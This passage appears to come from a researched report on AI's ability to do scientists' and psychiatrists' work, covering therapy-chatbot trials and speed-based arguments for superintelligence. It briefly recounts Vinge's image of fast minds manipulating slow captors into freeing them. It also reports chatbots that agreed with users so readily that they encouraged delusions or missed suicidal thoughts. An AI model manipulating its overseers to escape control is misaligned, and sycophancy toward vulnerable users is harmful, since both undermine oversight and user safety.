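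People did the laboratory work in all three studies, but robots can do some of it. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and gave the model the goal of producing a protein more cheaply. Over six rounds, it designed about 36,000 reactions, used the results to improve its designs, and cut the cost by about 40%. The experiment covered only one protein, and people still prepared the chemicals and supervised the equipment.

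These are small studies, and researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. They show that an AI can suggest hypotheses worth testing, but not whether its suggestions are better than a good biologist's, because none of them compared the AI with a group of biologists given the same assignment, budget and laboratory.

### Which parts of a scientist's work AI has done

The evidence is strongest for theorem proving. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Even Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, experts who build Lean's library and worry about what AI companies might do with it, agree that AI is now "remarkably good at proving theorems" (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*,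 2026).

AI is at an earlier stage in running experiments. It has designed experiments, analysed the results, and controlled robots doing a repetitive kind of chemistry. Much laboratory work is less predictable. A researcher may have to notice that a culture smells wrong, repair a pump, or persuade a hospital to share tissue samples. None of the studies above tested a machine on that kind of work.

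People chose the problem in almost every case. Alpöge and his colleagues wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems, and the biologists picked the diseases. Within those limits, the AI made important choices, such as Robin's decision to look for drugs that help the retina clear debris. Choosing a topic for a whole research programme is different because it means judging which questions will still matter in ten years, and it would take years to find out whether an AI had chosen well.

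Judging results involves several skills. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in the physicists' solutions. AI is less reliable at judging its own work. OpenAI's model didn't catch the sign error, and people chose the best of several attempts for some of the problems in OpenAI's submission to an earlier mathematics challenge. Claude's forecasts were no better. Mowshowitz writes that, shortly before the announcement, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

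Scientists also have to judge what is worth knowing. Avigad and colleagues object to plans to have AI formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible, because they fear that a badly organised effort would waste resources or do lasting damage even if every proof were correct. Lean can't determine what is worth knowing, and no benchmark in these studies measures how well an AI would judge it.

### Whether the tasks were ever AI-complete

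A defender of the emulation argument might reply that tasks machines can do were never AI-complete. This resembles the AI effect, the habit Shapiro noticed of no longer counting problems as AI once they are solved. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox". A well-known version, Tesler's theorem, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". For example, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had relied on brute force rather than understanding.

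Deep Blue could only play chess, so it showed that playing chess at the highest level doesn't require general intelligence. Anyone who had called chess AI-complete was right to change their mind. Reading distorted words and sorting photographs into categories don't require general intelligence either, since narrow programs do both.

Anyone who says a task is AI-complete, meaning that it requires general intelligence, is predicting that no narrow system will ever do it. One narrow system that does the task refutes that prediction, provided people have agreed beforehand which tasks count as AI-complete, how well a system must do them, and which other abilities would make it general. The claim is then as testable as most scientific claims, though no number of general systems could prove it, because someone might still build a narrow one that does the task.

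By that test, the label "AI-complete" fits conversation and programming better than chess. No narrow program can hold an open conversation as well as a person or fix unfamiliar software. The systems that do these things can also translate, answer questions about pictures and prove theorems. Translation followed the same pattern, since specialised programs did well on single sentences but general models later overtook them. Translation does seem to require a great deal of knowledge, as Bar-Hillel argued, but he was wrong to think that a computer couldn't acquire it.

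Results in mathematics give some support too. In 2024, Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 out of 42 points on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI. The comparison isn't clean because the systems differed in age as well as generality, but a system evidently didn't need to specialise in mathematics to do this well.

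Another possible explanation is that general systems got there first because developers put most of their money into them. Companies have commercial reasons to train one model for everything, since a model can learn many skills from the same text and one product can serve many customers. A fair test would require spending as much on a narrow system. Researchers have built narrow systems for important parts of science, and some have worked extremely well. Two creators of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

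A system can also be general without being at human level in everything. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, proving theorems does not require human-level general intelligence, so it is not AI-complete in the original sense. But a scientist's whole job might still be AI-complete, because it includes tasks more like planning a wedding, such as organising a large experiment with colleagues who disagree.

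The argument that AI-complete tasks require emulating the brain gets little support whether or not translation, conversation, programming and proving theorems were AI-complete. If they were, language models have done AI-complete tasks without emulating a brain. If they weren't, people who thought they were have repeatedly overestimated what a task requires, which is a reason to doubt the same judgement about science and psychiatry.

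## Clinical trials and surveys on AI in psychiatry

A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a course of psychiatric treatment that way. Researchers have to treat some patients with a machine, treat similar patients another way or not at all, and compare how they do. A psychiatrist's job includes at least six kinds of work that they could test:

1. interviewing patients, and often their families
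2. diagnosing what is wrong
3. prescribing drugs and watching for side effects
4. providing psychotherapy, or treatment by talking
5. judging how likely a patient is to commit suicide or hurt someone
6. making decisions with legal force, such as keeping a patient in hospital against their will

Most of the evidence is about psychotherapy, which psychologists and other therapists also provide. Researchers have tested AI much less on prescribing drugs and treating dangerous patients, the work that sets psychiatrists apart.

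### ELIZA, Colby and Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can keep asking questions without seeming to know anything about the world. It disturbed Weizenbaum that people confided in the program even when they knew how simple it was.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was more hopeful. In the same year, he and two colleagues described their own therapy program and suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Colby later built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients.

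Weizenbaum replied in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should not give computers work that calls for respect and understanding between human beings, whether or not computers can do it. This objection is moral rather than technical, so it does not support the claim that psychiatry needs an emulated brain.

Philosophers still disagree about whether AI should replace human therapists. In *Is AI the Future of Mental Healthcare?*, Minerva and Giubilini (2023) argue that if AI helped patients more, this would justify the loss of human contact. In *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse*, Kaplan, Palitsky and Raison (2025) think AI may be reliably better than people at psychotherapy within ten years. They fear that patients would then not notice they had lost something they need, the company of another conscious being.

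### Interviews, diagnosis and prescribing

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Research and Practice* (Buhr, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a German psychiatrist estimated that he could diagnose depression in 80% of cases as the patient walked through the door, and in perhaps 90% once the patient began to speak. He said a machine could surely learn to recognise the same patterns. Nobody checked his figures, but his view is notable because people often describe this kind of clinical intuition as uniquely human.

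Machines can also detect signs that a doctor never sees. Minerva and Giubilini describe software that looks for depression in the way people type, and studies in which longer gaps between a patient's phone calls warned of a schizophrenia relapse. Such software would raise many false alarms but, as they point out, human doctors do too, and they also miss cases, so even a mediocre program might be an improvement.

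Evidence on AI prescribing is limited. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which a language model with access to clinical guidelines chose the next treatment for patients with bipolar depression. It picked appropriate treatments about as often as experts did, and poor ones less often than ordinary clinicians. But this was a single structured test, and someone had already gathered the facts of each case. The review also cites tests of leading models that found large gaps in consistency and safety, especially when the model had to manage a patient over several exchanges. Prescribing in practice is closer to those tests, because a psychiatrist has to find out whether the patient took the pills and what else has changed before choosing the next drug.

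### The Therabot trial

The journal NEJM AI published the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot in March 2025. Researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing the chatbot, Therabot, since 2019. They trained it on dialogues they wrote to follow good practice in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts and change their behaviour.

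The trial included 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the Therabot app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users improved by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for worries about weight and body image. In all three groups, users' symptoms fell more than those of people on the waiting list.

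Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average. Their ratings of the therapeutic alliance, which covers trust and collaboration, were similar to those that patients give human therapists. They rated Therabot's resemblance to a real therapist 4.9 out of 7. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* also reports that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice.

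Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, concluded that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health fully on its own. By August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

### Why the comparison group matters

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot linked to Slingshot AI. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, which psychologists would call a large change, although 57% of the users belonged to a group that didn't respond. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the users would have improved without the chatbot. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many improve over the next few weeks with or without treatment.

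*Anna vs. Judith* describes a trial that assigned adults with social anxiety to one of two AI therapies or a waiting list. Over four weeks, symptoms fell by 0.79 and 0.72 standard deviations with the two therapies and by 0.54 on the waiting list. Neither therapy was significantly better than waiting when treatment ended, but one was significantly better a month later.

Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises an analysis that pooled 20 randomized trials of generative AI. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more than in the control groups, which is a small effect, and under a stricter calculation it was not clearly different from zero. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months.

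Other analyses differ on the size of the benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* puts it at 0.40 standard deviations for depression and almost exactly zero for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* gives 0.46 for depression, but the trials vary so much that the true average could be zero. Individual trials have also found no benefit. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes one among women who were pregnant or had recently given birth.

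These effects are no larger than those of much simpler programs. In the first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, students used Woebot, which relied mainly on scripted replies, for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

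Specialised training may not add much either. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in 147 adults. After three weeks, both chatbots had lowered scores on one of two depression questionnaires by almost the same amount. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

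### Comparisons with human therapists

The most informative comparison with people is a Stockholm trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), which randomly assigned 263 adults to a nine-week online self-help course or a waiting list. Some course participants also received weekly written feedback on their exercises from either an OpenAI model or one of 13 therapists, most of them psychology students about to qualify. The researchers misled half of each feedback group about who was writing to them. The table gives average scores on a 68-point social anxiety scale, on which participants started at about 40.

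| Group | People assigned | Score after nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Course with AI feedback | 88 | 28.2 |
| Course with human feedback | 88 | 24.2 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 40.0 |

Only about half the people on the course completed the final questionnaire. An analysis that also used everyone's weekly scores reduced the gap between human and AI feedback to 1.15 points, with a plausible range from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 against it. The researchers had decided to count the AI as no worse than the therapists only if the whole range stayed below 3.3 points against it. They had planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early, so the trial was too small to determine whether the AI's feedback was worse.

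The third row of the table is a bigger problem for the claim that AI can replace a therapist. People who got no feedback improved as much as those who got weekly feedback from a human. If the therapists' feedback made little difference to social anxiety, an AI could match their results without being any good at therapy. The no-feedback group was also small, so the trial may have missed a real benefit of feedback.

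A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent and never needed to change one. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that some people who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession. Per Carlbring, who led the study, said it had not shown that AI could replace psychologists.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese trial in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*. They told 60 anxious young adults that they would be talking to an AI. Half did, while the other half exchanged messages with trained undergraduates pretending to be an AI. Another 30 people received no treatment. After eight hours of therapy over four weeks, anxiety had fallen by 1.9 points on a 21-point scale in the AI group and by 3.6 points in the group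 treated by undergraduates. Neither result was significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis.

Participants nevertheless rated the undergraduates' therapy as more beneficial, 64 to 54. Prejudice against machines can't explain this, since everyone believed they were talking to a machine. In interviews, participants described the real AI as formulaic and poor at picking up emotional nuance. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already out of date by the 2024 trial, and the undergraduates may have done worse because they had to write like an AI.

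ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports on a much larger trial, with 995 distressed university students. After 12 weeks, a conversational AI had reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and by 2.15 points more than a waiting list. These figures imply that group therapy did no better than waiting, but the AI's advantage over the waiting list is still good evidence that it helped. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also tended to improve more, according to *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), although feeling better may have made them like it more.

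Other studies have graded the therapist's technique instead of the patient's recovery. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes one that rated a chatbot on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot was strong on empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the person. By contrast, Limbic, a company that sells therapy software, reported that its own system outscored human therapists on CBT in text sessions (Intelligibberish, *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial*, 2026). Other chatbots may therefore not share the first one's weakness, but Limbic's result needs independent confirmation.

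### Suicide risk and legal responsibility

Trials provide little evidence about how well AI handles dangerous situations, because researchers usually exclude the people most at risk. The Stockholm team excluded anyone with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or a recent suicide attempt. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone already receiving psychiatric treatment.

Most therapy chatbots are also designed to refer users in crisis to human services. When Therabot detects suicidal thoughts, it displays a button that calls the emergency services or a crisis line. The app that Kuta and colleagues tested sends users to a national helpline. A psychiatrist must also judge whether the patient is likely to act that night, whether a relative can stay with them, and whether it is safe to send them home. None of these trials tested an AI's ability to make those judgements.

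Outside trials, chatbots have sometimes done badly. *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* (Deveci and Ekmekci, 2026) examined four popular apps and found gaps in how they detect crises. It also cites news reports in which families linked long conversations with chatbots to the suicides of adolescents. In some of these cases, the chatbot had failed to recognise suicidal thoughts or respond properly. Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental illness, or agreed with users so readily that they encouraged delusions. Such cases show that serious failures happen, but not how often, or whether the same people would have been safer with no one to talk to.

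Deveci and Ekmekci also found that none of the four apps made clear who was responsible for bad advice. The terms of service mostly left responsibility with the user. A psychiatrist may have to justify a decision to a court, especially after detaining someone. Some ethicists argue that AI cannot carry this kind of responsibility because it lacks autonomy and consciousness. If they are right, a conscious brain emulation might be able to carry it, though a language model could not. This is the only part of the job where emulation could have an advantage in principle, and the advantage would come from its moral standing, not its clinical skill. Legislators could instead make a hospital or a supervising doctor responsible for the AI's decisions.

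### What psychiatrists expect

In a survey published in 2020, Murali Doraiswamy and colleagues asked 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries about the future of their work. Only 3.8% thought it likely that technology would make their jobs obsolete, and 17% thought AI was likely to replace human clinicians in providing empathetic care. Three quarters thought AI could take over medical records.

Psychiatrists explained more of their reasoning in later interviews. Between September 2023 and September 2024, Buhr and colleagues interviewed ten psychiatrists, four philosophers and a computer scientist in Germany. One psychiatrist said that some of what makes up a person emerges only through empathy and interaction, and can never enter an AI's calculations. The same psychiatrist could still imagine AI being more accurate than doctors, because it lacks their individual limitations and emotional preferences.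 Another wondered how to stop doctors from overruling an AI that had made the better decision. Deveci and Ekmekci interviewed five psychiatrists, whose concerns included the limits of digital empathy and a basic mismatch between AI and psychiatry.

These opinions are weak evidence about what is feasible. Fifteen interviews can show which arguments people make, but not how common they are or whether they are correct. The 2020 survey is larger, but it predates ChatGPT. Psychiatrists know their work best, but few of them study what AI can learn to do, and they have an obvious stake in the answer. Some claims are not based on tests of AI. *Is it possible for artificial intelligence (AI) to develop a personality?* (Molchanova, 2025) concludes that AI cannot replace the human element in therapy because it lacks intuition and emotional engagement, but does not measure whether patients do worse without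 them.

Patients' expectations can be just as misleading. Before the Stockholm trial began, 74% of the people screened rated the treatment as more credible if a human wrote the feedback. Participants' later beliefs about who wrote the feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms.

### What the trials imply about brain emulation

None of the programs in these trials copies a brain, so where they relieved symptoms better than waiting did, the task didn't require emulation. That task was limited to helping adults with mild or moderate symptoms through written conversations over a few weeks.

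A defender of the emulation argument could stop counting therapy as an AI-complete task without weakening the argument much. The Stockholm course relieved social anxiety without any feedback, and Woebot reduced depression with a script. If a self-help course can provide the treatment, the task doesn't require general intelligence and so isn't AI-complete.

The argument has to rest on harder cases, such as a man who hears voices, insists that he isn't ill and has stopped taking his medicine. His psychiatrist must notice what he leaves out, ask his sister about it, decide whether he is dangerous, and persuade him to accept treatment or else detain him. None of these trials gave an AI a case like that from beginning to end, so they can't show whether a machine without an emulated brain could handle it.

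The failures are not evidence for emulation either. Besides having human brains, the undergraduates in the Chinese trial had three months of selection and training, with supervision from an expert in CBT. The trial did not trace the chatbot's weakness to any feature of the brain that it lacked, and newer models may do better than GPT-3.5 did.

The Stockholm patients felt well understood, but that doesn't show whether the AI understood them. A person can feel understood by a program that only produces suitable words, as ELIZA's users did. As with Searle's Chinese room, though, whether a machine understands is a separate question from whether it can do the job.

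## The argument that a faster human-level mind is a superintelligence

Suppose engineers build a machine that can do a scientist's or a psychiatrist's whole job, with or without copying a brain. According to the speed argument, superintelligence would soon follow, because the engineers could run the same machine faster. Writers have defended versions of this idea for decades, but most combined it with the ideas that people could make many copies of the machine and that the machine could improve its own design.

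### What each writer added

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of self-improvement in 1965. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the central passage. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

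Good's reasoning doesn't depend on speed. It also starts from a machine far above human level, so it doesn't show that a machine only as clever as a person could begin the intelligence explosion. Even if each machine can design a better one, each improvement might be small or take decades.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called a mind with only a speed advantage weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would take more than running a human-equivalent mind faster, and he considered it the better guide to the future. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

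Vinge also argued that the first human-level machine might be fast from the start. Writing its software would probably involve many false starts, and computers would keep improving in the meantime. By the time someone found the right program, the hardware might be much more powerful than a brain. This surplus is known as a hardware overhang.

Bostrom's weak superintelligence is Vinge's speeded-up mind, but Bostrom also estimated how quickly it would speed up. He based his estimate on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. But he warned in 1998 that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next 15 years, so it can't be used to predict how quickly a human-level AI built today would speed up.

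Chalmers's 2010 argument about brain emulation continues from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to superintelligence. The first of these steps requires a method of building AI that people can extend. Copying brains is a poor candidate because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But Chalmers thought that emulated researchers on fast hardware might find a better method sooner than ordinary researchers would.

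He also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If human-level AIs take two years to design chips that are twice as fast, then on those chips they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time the AIs' speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. They would be no more intelligent than when they started. An intelligence explosion could happen without faster chips.

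Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, focused on how much each improvement adds. His 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which he summarises in *New report*, examines how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If the first improvement makes an AI 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the AI ends up only about 21% better. If every improvement adds another 10%, it is more than 100 times better after 50 rounds. Yudkowsky thought that an explosion could start well below Good's ultraintelligence, but he called the minimum conditions for one a great open uncertainty.

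### Speed, copies and self-improvement

An AI that is as good as a competent chemist can do ten years of thinking in one year if its owners run it ten times faster. If they run ten copies, they have ten competent chemists. If the AI improves its own design, they may get one excellent chemist.

Ten copies of a mind can read ten times as many papers in a week as one, but they can't divide up every problem. In a proof of a hundred steps, each of which depends on the one before, nine of the ten copies would have to wait for the tenth. A faster mind would finish the proof sooner. It can also do the work of a group by switching between tasks, so speed can usually replace copies.

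Human groups are bad at combining their members' abilities. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet, a match Yudkowsky discusses in his paper. A commenter on his post suggested one reason is that someone who joins a team of 5,000 spends most of the time on moves that other members have already considered.

Copies of an AI might cooperate better than people do. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, points out that copies could share goals and skills. If one copy became 10% better at earning money, its owners could replace all the others with copies of it, whereas people have to train each new employee separately. But identical copies would also have the same blind spots.

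Running a mind faster leaves less hardware for running copies of it. A computer with a thousand times the capacity that one mind needs could run a thousand minds at normal speed or ten at a hundred times normal speed. If the program can spread its work over enough processors, the computer could instead run one mind a thousand times faster.

Self-improvement doesn't require extra hardware, and it is the only one of the three that makes the mind itself better. It is also the least certain. Humans don't know how to redesign their own brains, so human-level intelligence may not be enough for an AI to redesign itself. But an AI could alter a copy of itself and test the result, which humans can't do with their brains.

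### Why a chip's speed is not a thinking speed

A neuron fires up to about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer chip goes through about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog essay that defends the speed argument, uses these figures to describe hypothetical minds running at ten million times human speed. Such a mind would experience a year in about three seconds, and as much time as has passed since the founding of Rome in a little over two hours.

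The essay also suggests that a superintelligence might have decades to think while a single neuron fires, but a speed-up of ten million would give it only about 14 hours, assuming the neuron fires 200 times a second, or once every five milliseconds.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a more cautious figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. They suppose that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike, the brief electrical signal that a neuron sends. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second. They put the fastest neurons at 100 spikes a second, so the computer is still 10,000 times faster. It could do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

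However, these ratios compare steps that do very different amounts of work. A neuron may combine signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, while a transistor only switches on or off. Neurons also all work at the same time, but a computer has far fewer processors than a brain has neurons, so each processor has to simulate many neurons in turn.

Suppose that emulating a brain at normal speed takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, one of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would run the emulation at the speed of a person's thought, even though each of its chips runs ten million times faster than a neuron. To run the emulation 10,000 times faster, it would need 10²² operations a second and would have to move data between its chips quickly enough to keep up.

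Yudkowsky and Soares state several of these limits themselves. Their figure isn't a forecast of what a full simulation of a neuron would require, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They have in mind special circuits with much of the brain's working built in, and would be surprised if that computation took many more than 1,000 steps in a row. They add that the simplest such device couldn't learn, because its rules would be fixed in the wiring. Transistors may already be fast enough for a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, but nobody has connected enough of them in the right way.

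Heat is another constraint on speed. The essayist Gwern notes in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that some comparisons make transistors as much as 25 million times faster than neurons, but that modern chips would overheat if they ran much faster than they do now. One writer has argued that data centres full of emulated brains would eventually move to the deep sea to keep cool.

### Why the first emulation might be slow

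A brain emulation is the clearest case for the speed argument, because a faster copy of a human mind would still think the same thoughts. With other kinds of AI, people can argue about whether the system is at human level.

But if emulation were the only way to reach human level, superintelligence might not follow quickly, because someone would probably run the first emulation as soon as it was possible, however slow it was. The economist James Miller described such a case in a 2008 blog post, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his example, a group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours to run an emulation at a tenth of human speed.

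If computing power doubled every 18 months, as Bostrom assumed in 1998, the emulation would need five years to reach human speed and another 15 to become a thousand times faster. More efficient software could shorten both periods. Gwern points out that the first emulation could also be fast from the start if scanning brains turned out to be harder than building computers. That seems more likely now than it did in 2008, since processing power has advanced much more than brain scanning, although memory is still a problem.

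Robin Hanson, whose forecasts for emulation run to a century or more, expected the first emulations to be expensive. Their makers would then try to simplify them without driving the emulated person mad. Hanson thought they would easily make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, after which further improvements would be hard to find. They would start selling emulations once one cost less than a human worker, after adjusting for its speed. The fastest would work on urgent projects such as designing better chips. Hanson expected the economy to settle into a faster rate of growth, with no project more than about a year ahead of its rivals.

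Hanson agreed, in a later exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, that emulation quality would have a sharp threshold. An almost accurate copy of a brain might be useless, while a slightly better one could hold a job. On his account, human-level AI could arrive suddenly even if its cost fell gradually.

Carl Shulman, another contributor to the debate, thought the first successful project could pull far ahead. Once an emulated engineer cost less to run than a human engineer cost to hire, the project could run the emulation fast while it studied a new field, then make thousands of copies of the trained version. Progress would depend on computers, no longer on the supply of experts. Shulman described the process with an equation:

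ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who do more research.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes a million researcher-years. A project with enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers would need about a century, while one with enough for a million would need about a year. The larger project could then run two million researchers on the same hardware. If the following doubling took two million researcher-years, it would take another year, and growth would be steady. Progress would speed up if that doubling took less work and slow down if it took more.

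Hanson replied that a company that is good at making emulations isn't necessarily good at making cheaper ones, and that rivals can invest in research too. He added that a company's own emulated engineers aren't cheap for it to use, because it could have sold every hour they spend on its research to someone else. Shulman answered that only the first project would know how to make emulations this cheaply, so it would get far more research for its money than its rivals.

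Yudkowsky was unimpressed by emulations themselves, describing Hanson's scenario as "just more of the same but faster". But he argued that anyone who understood emulated brains well enough to make them a thousand times more efficient could also make them more intelligent. Shulman's scenario depends on copies and research as well as speed, so neither showed that speed alone would be enough for superintelligence.

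Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, doubts that a copied mind could keep up with a brain. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he accepts that any computer can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, so he concludes that only human-like tissue can think like a human in real time. But different hardware can also be faster, as when a calculator adds much faster than a person does.

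Kelly's better argument is that a simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body. A fast emulation therefore has to leave something out, and researchers still don't know how much they can omit.

### Whether a faster mind would be a better one

Vinge also objected to equating speed with intelligence. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He thought rewiring the dog's mind first might make a difference. More time doesn't help a mind that lacks the necessary abilities, and some problems may be as far beyond humans as algebra is beyond dogs.

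In a 2022 debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson avoided this problem by starting with a genius. He imagined an AI that thinks exactly what Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year, it would do as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson thought almost anyone would call this AI superintelligent. He used an emulation only to show that superintelligence is possible in principle, and didn't expect engineers to build AI that way.

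Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein made little progress in quantum physics in later life, and he thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker did not think a machine that came up with such proposals in seconds would be superintelligent.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested speeding up a mediocre physicist instead, one who in 1910 still rejected relativity and atoms. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He accepted that a faster Einstein would have finished his great papers in days, but didn't think anyone could know how much more Einstein would have discovered. Aaronson allowed that a thousand more years might have added little, but called that view a "radical, non-obvious position".

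The example of a faster Einstein shows more about doing known work sooner than about doing better work. Einstein discovered relativity, so a faster Einstein would too. Nobody knows whether he would have kept making such discoveries for centuries or run out of ideas. Aaronson added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and thousands of copies that could talk to one another. This makes a stronger case for superintelligence, but it relies on variety and numbers as well as speed.

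Pinker also objected that there are too many possible theories to search through by speed alone. If a theory consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible theories, or about 10³⁰. A machine that tests them a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Scientists succeed because they look in promising places, which Pinker considered a matter of quality, not speed. Aaronson answered that the copied Einstein would already know where to look. That is true, but it means that the speed-up multiplies whatever ability the original has, so a faster copy of someone with very little ability, such as Davis's physicist, may still achieve very little.

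### Whether intelligence is one scale

Pinker also denied that intelligence is a single quantity that a superintelligence could have more of. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in some environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Kelly makes a similar point about animals. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't place squirrels above people on a single scale of intelligence.

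People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so the tests seem to provide a scale. Psychologists call the shared factor g. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson passes on the writer Sarah Constantin's question of why g shouldn't keep rising beyond the human range. Pinker compared g to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, he argued, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a super-athlete. He added that by the 1970s, simple programs could already beat everyone at parts of an IQ test, such as remembering long strings of digits.

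Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". He argued that anyone can imagine Superman, but no single change to the body would provide flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength. Aaronson replied that a 19th-century sceptic could have said the same about one device that plays music, sends letters and does accounts. He also saw no reason why human brains should be near the limit of intelligence, since the width of the birth canal restricts their size and evolution didn't select them for advanced mathematics.

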